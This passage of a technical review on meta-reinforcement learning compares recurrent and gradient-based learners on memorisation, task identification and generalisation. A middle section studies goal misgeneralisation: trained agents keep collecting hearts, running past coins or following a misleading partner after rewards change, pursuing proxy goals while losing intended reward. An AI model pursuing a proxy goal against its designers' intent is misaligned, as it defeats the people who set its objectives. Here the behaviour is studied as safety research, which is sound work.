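$$h_b \leftarrow g\Big(\sum_a z_a\, v_{ab}\Big), \qquad z = [\,h,\, o,\, r,\, u\,]$$

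where *z* joins the old hidden state *h*, the observation *o*, the last reward *r* and the last action *u* into one list, and *g* is a fixed nonlinear function.

In the first set of equations, the agent learns by changing *w*. Every weight in the network changes by the same rule, which depends only on the step size, the input at one end of the connection and the error at the other. In the second set, meta-training has fixed *v*, and the agent learns by changing *h*. Because each unit *b* has its own weights (*v*<sub>1b</sub>, *v*<sub>2b</sub> and so on), meta-training can produce a different learning rule for each unit.

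A recurrent learner can't cope with shuffled inputs because its input weights can't change. With backpropagation, the weights that would have developed on one input develop on another. The recurrent learner also can't accept a different number of inputs or actions, since *v* has a fixed size.

Learned objectives keep the symmetry only if their loss treats all the outputs alike. LPG and MetaGenRL are designed to meet this condition. LPG's loss receives only the log probability of the chosen action, and MetaGenRL's loss processes every action in the same way and adds up the results.

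MAML is a less clear case. Kirsch and colleagues count it among the symmetric methods, and its update rule is symmetric. But their argument requires initial weights drawn independently from one distribution, and MAML's are meta-trained. After the inputs are shuffled, each is paired with initial weights that suited a different input. MAML can change those weights, but unlike a randomly initialised network, it starts out dependent on input order.

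### A recurrent learner with the symmetries restored

To test whether the symmetries matter, Kirsch and colleagues built SymLA (symmetric learning agents), a recurrent learner that has them without using backpropagation.

1. The starting point is a one-layer network that connects every input *a* to every action *b*. A small recurrent network with its own memory *h*<sub>ab</sub> replaces each weight.
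2. All these small networks share one set of meta-trained weights, so they all follow the same learning rule.
3. At each step, the small network at position (*a*, *b*) receives input *a* of the observation, a signal for whether the agent last took action *b*, and the last reward.
4. Each small network sends a message forwards to its action and another backwards to its input. SymLA adds up the messages that arrive at each action and each input, and feeds the sums into the next update.
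5. One number in the sum for action *b* sets the probability of taking that action.

SymLA is still a black-box learner, because its shared weights stay fixed at test time and only the memories change. It also runs 256 times slower than an ordinary recurrent network if it has one small network, with 16 memory units, for each of the ordinary network's weights. In practice it may need fewer small networks.

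SymLA performed about as well as an ordinary recurrent network on Wang and colleagues' two-armed bandits. Both arms had the same distribution of payouts, so SymLA's symmetries gave it little advantage. The two learners also performed comparably on CartPole and two other control problems, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm) and MountainCar (getting an underpowered car up a hill), when the inputs and actions kept their original order. Shuffling them, which had made the ordinary network fail, did not worsen SymLA's performance.

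The result on shuffled inputs follows from SymLA's architecture, which cannot distinguish one input order from another. The experiment shows that a learner with this restriction can still solve the tasks by learning during its lifetime what each input and action does.

SymLA can also handle a different number of arms at test time by adding or removing small networks. Kirsch and colleagues trained it on bandits whose arms had independent payout rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and measured regret over 100 pulls.

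| Arms in training | Tested on 2 | Tested on 8 | Tested on 10 | Tested on 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

SymLA trained on eight-armed bandits did as well on twelve arms as SymLA trained on twelve. But SymLA trained on two arms failed completely on larger bandits, and SymLA trained on larger bandits had three to five times as much regret on two arms as SymLA trained on two. Kirsch and colleagues think that two-armed bandits allow a more specialised solution. With two arms, for example, a bad result from one is always a reason to try the other, but with eight arms it doesn't indicate which to try next. SymLA's symmetries prevent it from learning to prefer a particular arm, but they don't prevent it from specialising in other ways.

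The most demanding test was a transfer from a grid world to CartPole. The agent was rewarded for each move towards a target in the grid world, and for keeping the pole upright and the cart near the centre in CartPole. During its lifetime in CartPole, SymLA came to earn more reward than a random policy, but the ordinary recurrent network did not. Grid-world observations consist of zeros and ones, while CartPole's vary continuously, so the researchers supplemented the symmetries by applying a new random linear transformation to the observations in each training lifetime. They say the mismatch would have hindered transfer without this extra variety.

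SymLA also has fewer meta-trained weights per unit of memory than an ordinary recurrent network. An ordinary recurrent network with *n* hidden units holds *n* numbers in memory and has at least *n*² weights, which can store details of the training tasks. SymLA's memory grows with the number of inputs and actions, while the number of shared weights stays the same. The experiments show that SymLA generalises better, but they don't separate the effect of its symmetries from the effect of having fewer weights per unit of memory.

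### When the observation gives the task away

A learner can ignore its experience if the current observation is enough to solve every training task. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, gave this kind of memorisation a formal definition. Let ŷ\* be the learner's prediction for a new input *x*\*, 𝒟 the data it has from the current task, and θ its meta-trained weights. Memorisation is complete when

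$$I(\hat{y}^*;\, \mathcal{D} \mid x^*, \theta) = 0,$$

which means that, given the input and the weights, the task's data have no influence on the prediction. This does harm only if the data are necessary for a correct answer.

In one experiment, each task was an object, and the learner had to predict from an image how far the object was rotated from a reference position. For a new object, only the labelled examples reveal the reference position. But with just 50 training objects, a network could learn to recognise each one and recall its reference position without using the examples. Yin and colleagues tested MAML and a conditional neural process (CNP), a black-box learner that summarises the examples in a vector. On 15 new objects, the mean squared errors were 5.39 for MAML and 8.48 for CNP. When the researchers penalised the information held in weights that adaptation doesn't change, to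 discourage memorisation, the errors fell to 2.26 and 2.89. Weight decay, a standard remedy for ordinary overfitting, reduced CNP's error only to 6.86.

Networks that memorised had lower training errors than networks that used the examples. The outer loop therefore did not select for adaptation, and more training would not have helped.

Another experiment, by Yin and colleagues, changed only the information in the input. MAML and CNP could both learn to fit sine curves of different heights from a few points. When the input also included a label that identified the height, both learners came to rely on the label. When the label was random in the tests, CNP's mean squared error was about 0.9, worse than the roughly 0.7 from always drawing a curve of average height. MAML's errors were between 0.13 and 0.46.

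MAML can therefore also memorise. When each handwritten character kept the same label in all training tasks, MAML was then given one example of each of 20 new characters and classified them with 7.8% accuracy, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. The penalty on stored information raised accuracy to 83.3%. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) treats memorisation as a matter of degree and reports that when MAML memorises, its adapted weights are nearly the same for every task. Yin and colleagues note that MAML can in principle still use a new task's data, because it takes gradient steps on them, although a poor starting point makes this harder. CNP takes no such steps and can use the new data only through its summary of the examples, which it did not learn to use in training.

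All of this evidence is from supervised learning. In RL, the agent's state may reveal the task even without a label. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a grid world with a hidden wind that changes between episodes. After a few steps, the agent's position indicates which way the wind has been blowing, so an agent without memory can respond to the wind. Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how much knowing the true wind would improve predictions of the next state. The improvement in log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, was 0.871 when averaged evenly over positions, movements and winds, but only 0.077 on the states that an agent visited while moving at random.

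Part of this drop came from time the agent spent against walls, where the wind has no effect, but most of it came from the evidence that the agent's position gave about the wind. When the researchers moved the agent to a random place every two steps, the value of knowing the wind rose to 0.723, although the moves also changed which states the agent visited. An experimenter can therefore vary the physics of a task widely and still give a learner little reason to use its memory. The agents in these experiments acted at random, so the results show that a shortcut exists but not that meta-trained agents use it.

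### Identifying a task or learning it

A learner that does use its experience may use it only to work out which training task it faces. The ideal learner for the two-task bandit was of this kind. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, separate this process from genuine learning. They studied world models, which are networks that predict what an environment will do next. A world model that identifies environments predicts the next observation *o* by

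$$\hat{p}_{\text{identify}}(o \mid q, C) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \hat{p}(e \mid q, C)\;\hat{p}_e(o \mid q)$$

where *q* is the current situation and action, *C* is the record of earlier steps, and ℰ is the set of training environments. The predictions *p̂*<sub>e</sub> for each environment are stored in the weights, and experience only decides how much weight each one gets. A world model that learns uses

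$$\hat{p}_{\text{learn}}(o \mid q, C) = \frac{p(q, o \mid C)}{p(q \mid C)},$$

which is how often *o* followed *q* in the record. It needs no stored environments.

Wang, Chen and colleagues derived upper bounds on the error of each in a new environment *e*₀ after *T* steps, measured by total variation distance:

$$\text{identify:}\quad \min\!\left[\frac{\alpha\,(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{3\sqrt{T}},\; D\right] + \min_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \mathrm{TV}(\hat{p}_e, p_{e_0})$$

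$$\text{learn:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O|\,|S|\,|A|\,\log(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}$$

Here α is a constant, *D* is the largest difference between any two training environments, and |*O*|, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. The second bound holds with probability 1 − δ once *T* is large enough. The last term of the first bound is the mismatch between the new environment and the most similar stored one, which doesn't shrink as the record gets longer.

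The bound on learning is very loose. For a 5 × 5 grid with four moves and δ = 0.05, it falls to 0.1 only after about 3.8 million steps, though a real learner could be far quicker. The bounds are more useful for showing that learning gets harder as the environment gets larger, while identification gets harder as the number of training environments grows. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a few complex environments favours identification. They also suggest that long training favours it, because the predictions stored in the weights keep improving.

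Both processes improve with experience on the training tasks, so performance there can't be used to tell them apart. On a task outside the training set, an identifier's error should level off while a learner's keeps falling. For a network trained only on arms that pay 10% or 90% of the time, another good test would be a single arm that pays half the time. A learner's prediction would settle near 50%. An identifier can predict 50% only while it is undecided between the two training rates, and the random run of results will usually push it towards one of them.

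The results for RL agents so far are only suggestive. The VariBAD agent always went left, and RL² failed to improve over 2 million steps of Coinrun. An identifier would be expected to behave this way, but so could an agent that explored too little or had a poor memory. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that experiments with cart-poles and mazes agree with their theory. However, world models don't choose actions, and the theory assumes that the record covers all states and actions evenly, whereas an agent seeking reward soon avoids most of them.

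In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues describe task-inference methods, such as VariBAD, that explicitly train the inner loop to identify the task within the training distribution. In most of their experiments, a recurrent network trained only on reward earned at least as much reward as these methods when it generated the weights of a separate policy network. We therefore can't tell from high reward what kind of process a network has learned.

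In one grid world, the agent starts in a corner and its reward at every step depends on its distance from the goal. The agent may have learned only to move up or right until the reward stops improving. This rule requires neither a stored list of goals nor a model of the grid, and it would also work on a larger grid.

Gradient-based learners can identify tasks too, but further gradient steps can take them beyond the tasks stored in their initial weights.

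### Short lifetimes and limited memory

A learner trained on short lifetimes may never have had enough time for learning to increase its total reward. In Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, suppose that σ<sub>p</sub> is 1 and that single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 3. By their formula, no number of trial pulls increases the expected total reward in a lifetime of 100 pulls. In a lifetime of 1,000 pulls on the same tasks, about 22 trial pulls are best and increase the expected total reward by about 25. In the trained networks, the boundary between learning and not learning shifted with the training lifetime as the formula predicted.

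The pattern was similar in a 6 × 6 maze with three rewarding objects. The least valuable object was always in the same place, a better one was in one of five places, and the best was in one of 11 places along the far edges. After reaching an object, the agent returned to its starting corner. Agents trained on very short lifetimes kept returning to the fixed object, even when tested for 100 steps. Agents trained on longer lifetimes searched for the better object, and those trained on the longest searched for the best one. Reward per step fell the more the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime, whether shorter or longer.

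These agents also received a clock signal, which they used to switch to the nearby object when too little time was left to reach the distant one. Some of the performance drop on lifetimes of unfamiliar length may therefore come from the unfamiliar clock signal rather than from a general inability to keep learning.

Even when learning is the better strategy, meta-training doesn't always produce it. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different random initial weights on the same bandits, close to the boundary but on the side where learning is better. Some networks never tried the uncertain arm, and others learned properly. Away from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike. Yin and colleagues found that training on rotated objects could end in either memorisation or adaptation, partly by chance. An average over three or five training runs, which is typical in this literature,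 can therefore mix agents that learn with agents that don't.

MAML is also meta-trained for a fixed and usually small number of gradient steps. Finn and Levine's sine-curve experiments suggest that this restricts MAML less than a fixed training length restricts a recurrent learner, since MAML kept improving when it took more steps than it was meta-trained for. A gradient-based learner can also store what it learns in all its weights, whereas a recurrent learner can store it only in its hidden state.

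Limited memory could favour identifying a known task over learning a new one. An agent has to estimate 50 average rewards and 500 transition probabilities to fully learn an unfamiliar MDP with ten states and five actions, but it needs only ten bits to remember which of 1,000 known MDPs it is in. It is unclear whether this affects trained networks, because Lange and Sprekeler used 48 memory units for the bandits and 256 for the maze but did not compare different sizes on the same task. Bhatia and colleagues observed that RL²'s performance declined over long lifetimes on small MDPs. A shortage of memory could explain this decline, but difficulty in training networks on long histories could explain it equally well.

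## What does the learner pursue when the rewards are changed?

A recurrent learner that fails with shuffled inputs or in an unfamiliar body may not know how to act there. That explanation is much weaker when only the rewards change, because the agent can still reach everything it could reach before. When Kirsch and colleagues changed only the rewards in a small grid world, their recurrent learner kept collecting the object that had earned reward in training, even though collecting it now reduced its total reward.

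### Hearts and traps

The grid contains an agent, a heart and a trap, all placed at random in each episode. The heart gives a reward of +1, the trap gives −1, and nothing else gives a reward. The agent sees the grid as an image with separate layers for its own position, the heart and the trap. It also receives its last reward as an input. A lifetime lasts 500 steps and spans several episodes.

After meta-training, the recurrent learner went directly to the heart in each episode. Kirsch and colleagues then swapped the rewards and tested the same learner again, using three meta-training runs and 100 test runs. The learner kept collecting hearts and earned negative reward. SymLA, their recurrent learner with built-in symmetries, began near zero reward and gradually learned to collect the object that now gave a positive reward.

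Swapping the rewards is equivalent to swapping the heart and trap layers of the image, and shuffling the inputs does not affect SymLA. It therefore had no preference for hearts to unlearn, so its success is only limited evidence that it can detect a change. For the same reason, SymLA has to learn what reward hearts give even in the ordinary world, where the recurrent learner earns reward from the start.

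The recurrent learner did not need to use its reward input during meta-training. Positions varied, but the agent could see them, and hearts always gave reward, so there was in effect only one training task. The experiment is therefore an extreme case of the problem Lange and Sprekeler studied, in which a network gains nothing by learning a fact that never changes.

### Three explanations for collecting hearts

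The network may learn nothing about reward during its lifetime. It would then be a fixed policy that walks to whatever appears in the heart layer, regardless of its reward input.

The network may instead be an inner optimiser whose goal is to get hearts. It would then work out how to get them in each new situation, and it would keep doing so even if it lost reward.

The agent could also be a reward-learner, which pursues reward and learns from experience where to find it, but starts from a prior that excludes the swap. It would keep expecting the next heart to give reward, however much reward it lost on the last one.

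| Test after the swap | Fixed policy | Optimiser seeking hearts | Reward-learner with a narrow prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer lifetime | Still collects hearts | Still collects hearts | Still collects hearts if the prior gives the swap no weight |
| Unfamiliar obstacle in front of the heart | Probably gets stuck | Finds a way round | Finds a way round if it can learn the layout |
| New object that pays +1 | No systematic response | Ignores it, unless it helps to reach hearts | Learns to collect it, if the prior allows new objects to pay |

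Kirsch and colleagues tested only the swap, in lifetimes of 500 steps, and all three explanations predict their result. They did not test longer lifetimes, new obstacles or new objects in this world. The fixed policy is the simplest explanation, and the training tasks required nothing more.

Longer lifetimes would help least in choosing between the explanations, because all three predict the same behaviour if the prior gives the swap no weight. An eventual switch to traps would, however, rule out a fixed policy. New objects would be more useful but need some preparation. An ordinary recurrent network has a fixed number of inputs, so the researchers would have to include a third object in meta-training and vary its reward from one lifetime to the next. If the network learned that object's value in each lifetime but kept collecting hearts at a loss, this would show that it can learn from reward,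 and its failure with hearts would point to a narrow prior or a separate preference for hearts.

### How many bad hearts would it take?

The reward-learner can be worked out exactly for an ideal Bayesian. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the training tasks had swapped rewards. After a history *h*, the odds that the current task is one of them are

$$\frac{P(\text{swapped}\mid h)}{P(\text{normal}\mid h)} = \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{P(h\mid \text{swapped})}{P(h\mid \text{normal})}.$$

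Hearts always give −1 in a swapped task and never do in a normal one. After one such heart, the learner can therefore infer that the task is swapped, however small *e* is, as long as it is above zero, and it collects traps from then on. At *e* = 0 the formula divides zero by zero, so Bayes' rule does not constrain what the network does.

Adding a little noise to the rewards avoids the division by zero. If one reward in ten has the wrong sign, each contradictory reward multiplies the odds of a swap by nine. The swap becomes the more likely explanation after three contradictory rewards in a row if *e* = 1%, and after seven if *e* is one in a million. If *e* = 0, the odds stay at zero no matter how many contradictory rewards the learner receives.

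An ideal learner switches quickly even when swapped tasks are extremely rare, but meta-training has little reason to produce such a learner. Suppose an agent collects *N* objects in a lifetime and the rewards have no noise. An agent that always takes hearts earns *N* in a normal task and −*N* in a swapped one. An agent that switches after the first bad heart earns *N* and *N* − 2. Averaged over the training tasks, switching is worth

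$$2e(N-1)$$

more reward per lifetime. With 50 objects, the gain is 9.8 at *e* = 10%, about 1 at *e* = 1%, and about 0.01 at *e* = 0.01%, where the total is nearly 50.

The learning signal also becomes irregular. In each outer update, Kirsch and colleagues evaluated 512 variations of the weights ten times each, for a total of 5,120 lifetimes. If every lifetime drew its task independently and *e* were 0.01%, about 60% of the updates would include no swapped task. When a swapped task did come up, it would favour only the variations whose reward input already affected what they collected. A real network could therefore end up collecting hearts regardless.

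Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a more general result of this kind. They consider a true goal and a proxy goal that call for different behaviour in at most a small fraction ε of the training levels, where a level is one version of the environment, such as one maze. If returns lie between 0 and 1, some policy comes within ε of the best possible training return but pursues the proxy goal at test time. The heart collector fits this pattern. When lifetime return is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it scores *e*(*N* − 1)/*N* less than the switching agent, a gap slightly smaller than *e*.

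The theorem proves only that such a policy exists, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents. In one environment, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. The researchers varied the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. Agents trained in the ordinary way went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until that share reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

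These agents could see where the cheese was. A recurrent learner in the heart-and-trap world would have to discover the swap from its rewards and then remember it, which is probably harder to learn from rare examples. The thresholds are therefore no guide to how large *e* would need to be in that world.

### Lost skill or wrong goal

An agent in unfamiliar conditions may lose its skills, or it may keep them and use them for the wrong purpose. Safety researchers call the first a failure of capability and the second goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the distinction formal by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ through the environment:

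$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent pursues some reward function *R*, and the second is its probability if the agent follows some unoptimised policy *d*. The weights η are priors over reward functions and policies. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

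Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, where the only reward is 10 for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it in random places after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. When the coin was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better.

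Success rates alone can hide this kind of failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept running to the right. Its small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues' agents learned other substitutes for the intended goal. One agent, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, because the two always went together, as hearts and reward did in the grid world. Another agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. After training where keys were scarce, it tended to collect every key before opening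 the remaining chests, even when it had more keys than it could use. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explores whether an agent's training history can predict such choices, using ideas from psychological models of associative learning.

Unlike the heart collector, the CoinRun agent had no memory. It was a feedforward network whose weights were fixed at test time, so it couldn't have learned from missing the coin. Its behaviour still looked clearly goal-directed. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal therefore doesn't show that a network contains a learner, let alone an inner optimiser.

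*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer parallel. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed at random from episode to episode. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent received its past reward as an input, as in the heart-and-trap world, but it kept following the partner and accumulated negative reward. Moving randomly or staying still would usually have earned 0 or 1.

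The correct order varied between episodes, so this agent did have to learn it each time, but it had learned to get the order from its partner. A learner can therefore adapt successfully in training without using reward as evidence, even if reward is among its inputs.

When Shah and colleagues turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of capability. RL² may have failed in both ways in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, keeping its skills when the goals moved to another side of the circle but losing them when it had to control an unfamiliar body.

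### Which kind of failure is the heart collector?

The heart collector can still walk to an object it chooses, so it hasn't lost its skill at moving. Whether its goal is wrong depends on what explains its behaviour. If it is an optimiser that seeks hearts, it has the wrong goal. If it is a reward-learner with a narrow prior, it has the intended goal but a false belief about how to achieve it, so its failure is one of competence, even though it looks purposeful. If it is a fixed policy, the question may have no definite answer.

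The standard definitions do not distinguish these cases. Langosco and colleagues judge an agent by its path, and all three kinds of network could produce the same path. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little fine-tuning would enable it to do the task well. They do not require an internal representation of a goal, and fine-tuning might quickly redirect any of the three networks.

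However, the difference affects which remedy would work. A reward-learner with false beliefs needs a wider prior or better evidence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better world model should reduce an agent's capability failures, but can make things worse if the agent plans towards the wrong goal, because it then pursues that goal more effectively. In the grid world, better planning would get the optimiser to its hearts sooner, and it would lose more reward.

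### More recent tests

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained a learner to control a simulated two-legged walker in 10,000 variations. These differed in body shape, joints, motors and ground friction, so the learner had something real to learn. During training, the reward was always for walking forwards, and each lifetime consisted of two episodes. The researchers then tested the learner in new bodies with rewards for walking backwards, crouching and walking in a crouch.

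Ordinary meta-RL did not follow the new rewards in any of these three tests. The test of walking backwards is the most similar to the swap of hearts and traps. Its reward for speed is zero at 1 metre per second forwards, half the maximum at rest, and the full amount at 1 metre per second backwards. A walker that carried on as trained would therefore earn less than one that stood still. Training on varied bodies had evidently not taught the learner to respond to changes in the reward.

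Grigsby and colleagues compared this with a method that infers the reward outside the policy. They train a policy to pursue many possible objectives, each given by a list of numbers *z*. In a new task, a hand-written routine looks for the *z* that best fits the rewards so far:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2$$

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward received in state *s*<sub>i</sub> and φ(*s*<sub>i</sub>) a list of learned features of that state. With this method, the walker kept improving on all three new rewards well beyond the two episodes of a training lifetime. The policy's weights were fixed here too, so fixed weights alone do not explain why the ordinary learner ignored the rewards. The routine has no built-in preference for the training reward, although it can find only objectives that the features can express.

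The same researchers also trained a simulated robot arm on 45 tasks with many different rewards, then rewarded it for reaching a hidden position. With ordinary meta-RL, its success rate stayed near chance. It improved steadily when it used a method that inferred the reward, but neither method did well on five new manipulation tasks. Some variety in training rewards is therefore not always enough to make a learner pursue a new one.

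Large language models can also improve at a task when their prompt includes earlier attempts and the reward for each. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rewards contribute to this improvement. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B true, flipped, random or no rewards. The model had 50 attempts at each programming problem and ten at each task in a simulated science laboratory.

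All four versions clearly beat a model without a record of earlier attempts. Random rewards and no rewards both worked as well as true ones, to within the variation between runs. Flipped rewards were slightly worse on the programming problems but still much closer to true rewards than to no record. Unlike in the swap of hearts and traps, the real task stayed the same and only the reported rewards were false, so ignoring them was harmless.

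To check other models, Kwon and colleagues showed six of them the same five earlier attempts at each problem and varied only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 14 (3.9%) did better with true rewards than with random rewards, flipped rewards or no record of earlier attempts. Another 133 improved on having no record but did at least as well with false rewards. The 3.9% probably understates how sensitive the models are to reward, because Kwon and colleagues counted ties as insensitive. Many scores must have tied, perhaps because several versions solved the problem completely. Without ties, true rewards should have come first in at least a third of the 147 cases that improved, even if the rewards had made no difference.

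A further test measured how often Qwen repeated its earlier programs. With no record of them, it reproduced the worst of ten earlier programs in 0.7% of attempts. Showing it all ten without rewards raised this to 3.1%, and adding the true rewards lowered it only to 2.5%. For the best program, the corresponding rates were 1.1%, 1.8% and 3.0%. Adding the rewards made Qwen repeat the best program more often and the worst less often, but it still repeated the worst program more often than it did with no record.

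Another way to reverse a task is to change what its symbols mean. *AutoEnv* (2025) did this with language-model agents, for example by swapping the symbols for walls and empty floor. Agents that received a hint could often describe the inversion but struggled to turn that insight into a good policy. In a pattern-completion task with inverted pixel values, a Gemini model received only zero rewards and error messages as feedback. It repeated the same wrong rule for many steps and scored 8.62%.

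Nearly all of these tests change the reward or symbols at the start of a task. Run and Ding (2026) argue in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that success on new tasks doesn't show whether an agent can recover from a change partway through a lifetime. After such a change, some of the agent's memory is misleading, and it has to reinterpret rewards it has already seen.

Agents whose weights keep changing can recover when the rewards are switched. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reversed the sign of the reward for agents trained with Disco, a learned update rule, and with A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm. Both ended with normalised scores close to 1, as did a version of Disco whose own memory was frozen while the agent's weights kept updating. With the observations reversed instead, Disco ended at 0.992 and A2C at 0.326. Continued weight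 updates therefore did not guarantee that A2C would recover from every change.

Even an agent that keeps learning may correct its goal too late. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became more skilled, it cleared almost all of them, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent wiped out the trees and could not recover.

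## Does more varied meta-training remove the brittleness?

The failures described so far could come from how recurrent learners work or from their narrow sets of training tasks. If narrow training is the cause, more tasks and more varied ones should help, and they do up to a point. With roughly 10,000 training tasks, black-box learners can cope with new tasks from the same source, and in one supervised experiment a black-box learner beat gradient-based ones even on unfamiliar data. However, performance still tends to drop outside a broad training distribution, and broad training can slow adaptation.

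Many claims of generalisation rest on new samples from the training distribution, so it matters where each study's test tasks came from.

### Thousands of levels

In *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Alver and Precup (2020) measured how many training tasks RL² needs. They used two games from Procgen, a collection of video games with procedurally generated levels. In Heist, the agent collects keys, unlocks doors and reaches a gem. In ModifiedCoinrun, it looks for a coin at the far left or far right of the level. The only reward is 10 for reaching the gem or coin. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and each lifetime consists of two episodes on the same level. It should therefore explore in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second.

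The researchers trained agents on sets of 10 to 100,000 levels and tested them on held-out levels from the same generator. With small training sets, agents scored much better on the training levels than on the held-out ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels, about as many as ordinary RL agents need. The gap was still large at 200 and 500 levels, which Procgen's designers recommend for its easy and regular modes. The gap was smaller in Heist at these sizes, but only because RL² also did badly on the training levels.

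These scores mix two kinds of overfitting. An agent can fail on a new level because it hasn't learned how to explore and remember, or because it is bad at moving through unfamiliar layouts. But Alver and Precup also found that only agents trained on enough levels explored first and then went straight to the target, so the number of levels did affect the learning procedure.

Mandi and colleagues' RL² agents did not improve on new Coinrun levels, although they had trained on up to 10,000. This may be partly because they played the original Coinrun, which requires no exploration. The coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent has little to remember from one episode to the next. Alver and Precup modified the game so that it would require exploration.

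A second experiment tested agents on some levels from outside the training distribution. The agents trained on 100,000 easy, mixed or hard levels, then faced new levels of mixed difficulty. In Heist, training on easy levels was enough to do well on the new levels. In ModifiedCoinrun, only training on mixed levels worked, and training on hard levels alone could prevent learning. Alver and Precup attribute the difference to the risk of dying. An agent can explore Heist safely, but in ModifiedCoinrun an early death can end the first episode before the agent has discovered anything useful.

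### From memorising to learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, followed the change in more detail, in supervised learning. They made each task from a standard set of images, such as MNIST's handwritten digits. For task *k*, they drew a random matrix *A*<sup>(k)</sup> and a random reassignment ρ<sup>(k)</sup> of the ten labels, and replaced every image *x* and label *y* by

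$$\big(A^{(k)}x,\; \rho^{(k)}(y)\big).$$

The matrix scrambles the pixels, and the reassignment might turn every 3 into a 7. A transformer with fixed weights then saw a sequence of examples from one task and predicted each label before seeing it. As the number of training tasks grew, its behaviour passed through three phases:

1. With few tasks, it memorised them. It predicted well from the start on the training tasks and did not improve with further examples.
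2. With more tasks, it learned to identify them. Its predictions improved with examples, but only on tasks from the training set.
3. With at least 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved with examples on new tasks.

New scrambles of the same digits are fresh samples from the training distribution. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues also tested the network on different sets of images, which lie outside that distribution. The table gives the accuracy on the hundredth example after meta-training on scrambled digits. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters and CIFAR10 colour photographs. Random guessing would give 10%.

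| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% |
| MAML | 53.7% | 48.4% | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% |
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% |

The transformer beat MAML on all four, including the three it had not trained on. In Finn and Levine's experiments, MAML had beaten black-box learners outside the training range, but those learners had trained on a single family of curves or characters. The new result is the best evidence that narrow training, rather than the black-box design, causes much of the brittleness. But the test was short, and both gradient-based learners improved more slowly than the transformer, so they might have caught up with more data.

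Varied training did not remove the brittleness of the LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues found that memory size was a better predictor of a network's ability to learn than its number of weights. Different architectures with the same amount of memory performed about equally well. A transformer has far more memory because it can look back at every earlier example, whereas an LSTM has to compress them all into its hidden state. These findings support the earlier suggestion that limited memory favours specialised learners, at least in supervised learning.

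Variety also made meta-training harder. The loss could stay almost flat for about 35,000 steps before it suddenly fell, and the flat period grew longer with more tasks. Some networks trained on very many tasks had still not begun to learn when training stopped at 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened the flat period, and using the same label assignment for part of every batch removed it completely. The network memorised this easy case and then learned the general procedure.

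As in Finn and Levine's experiments, the learner receives the correct labels and doesn't have to explore. Every task also has the same number of inputs and ten possible labels, so even a new set of images has a familiar format.

### Which tasks to include

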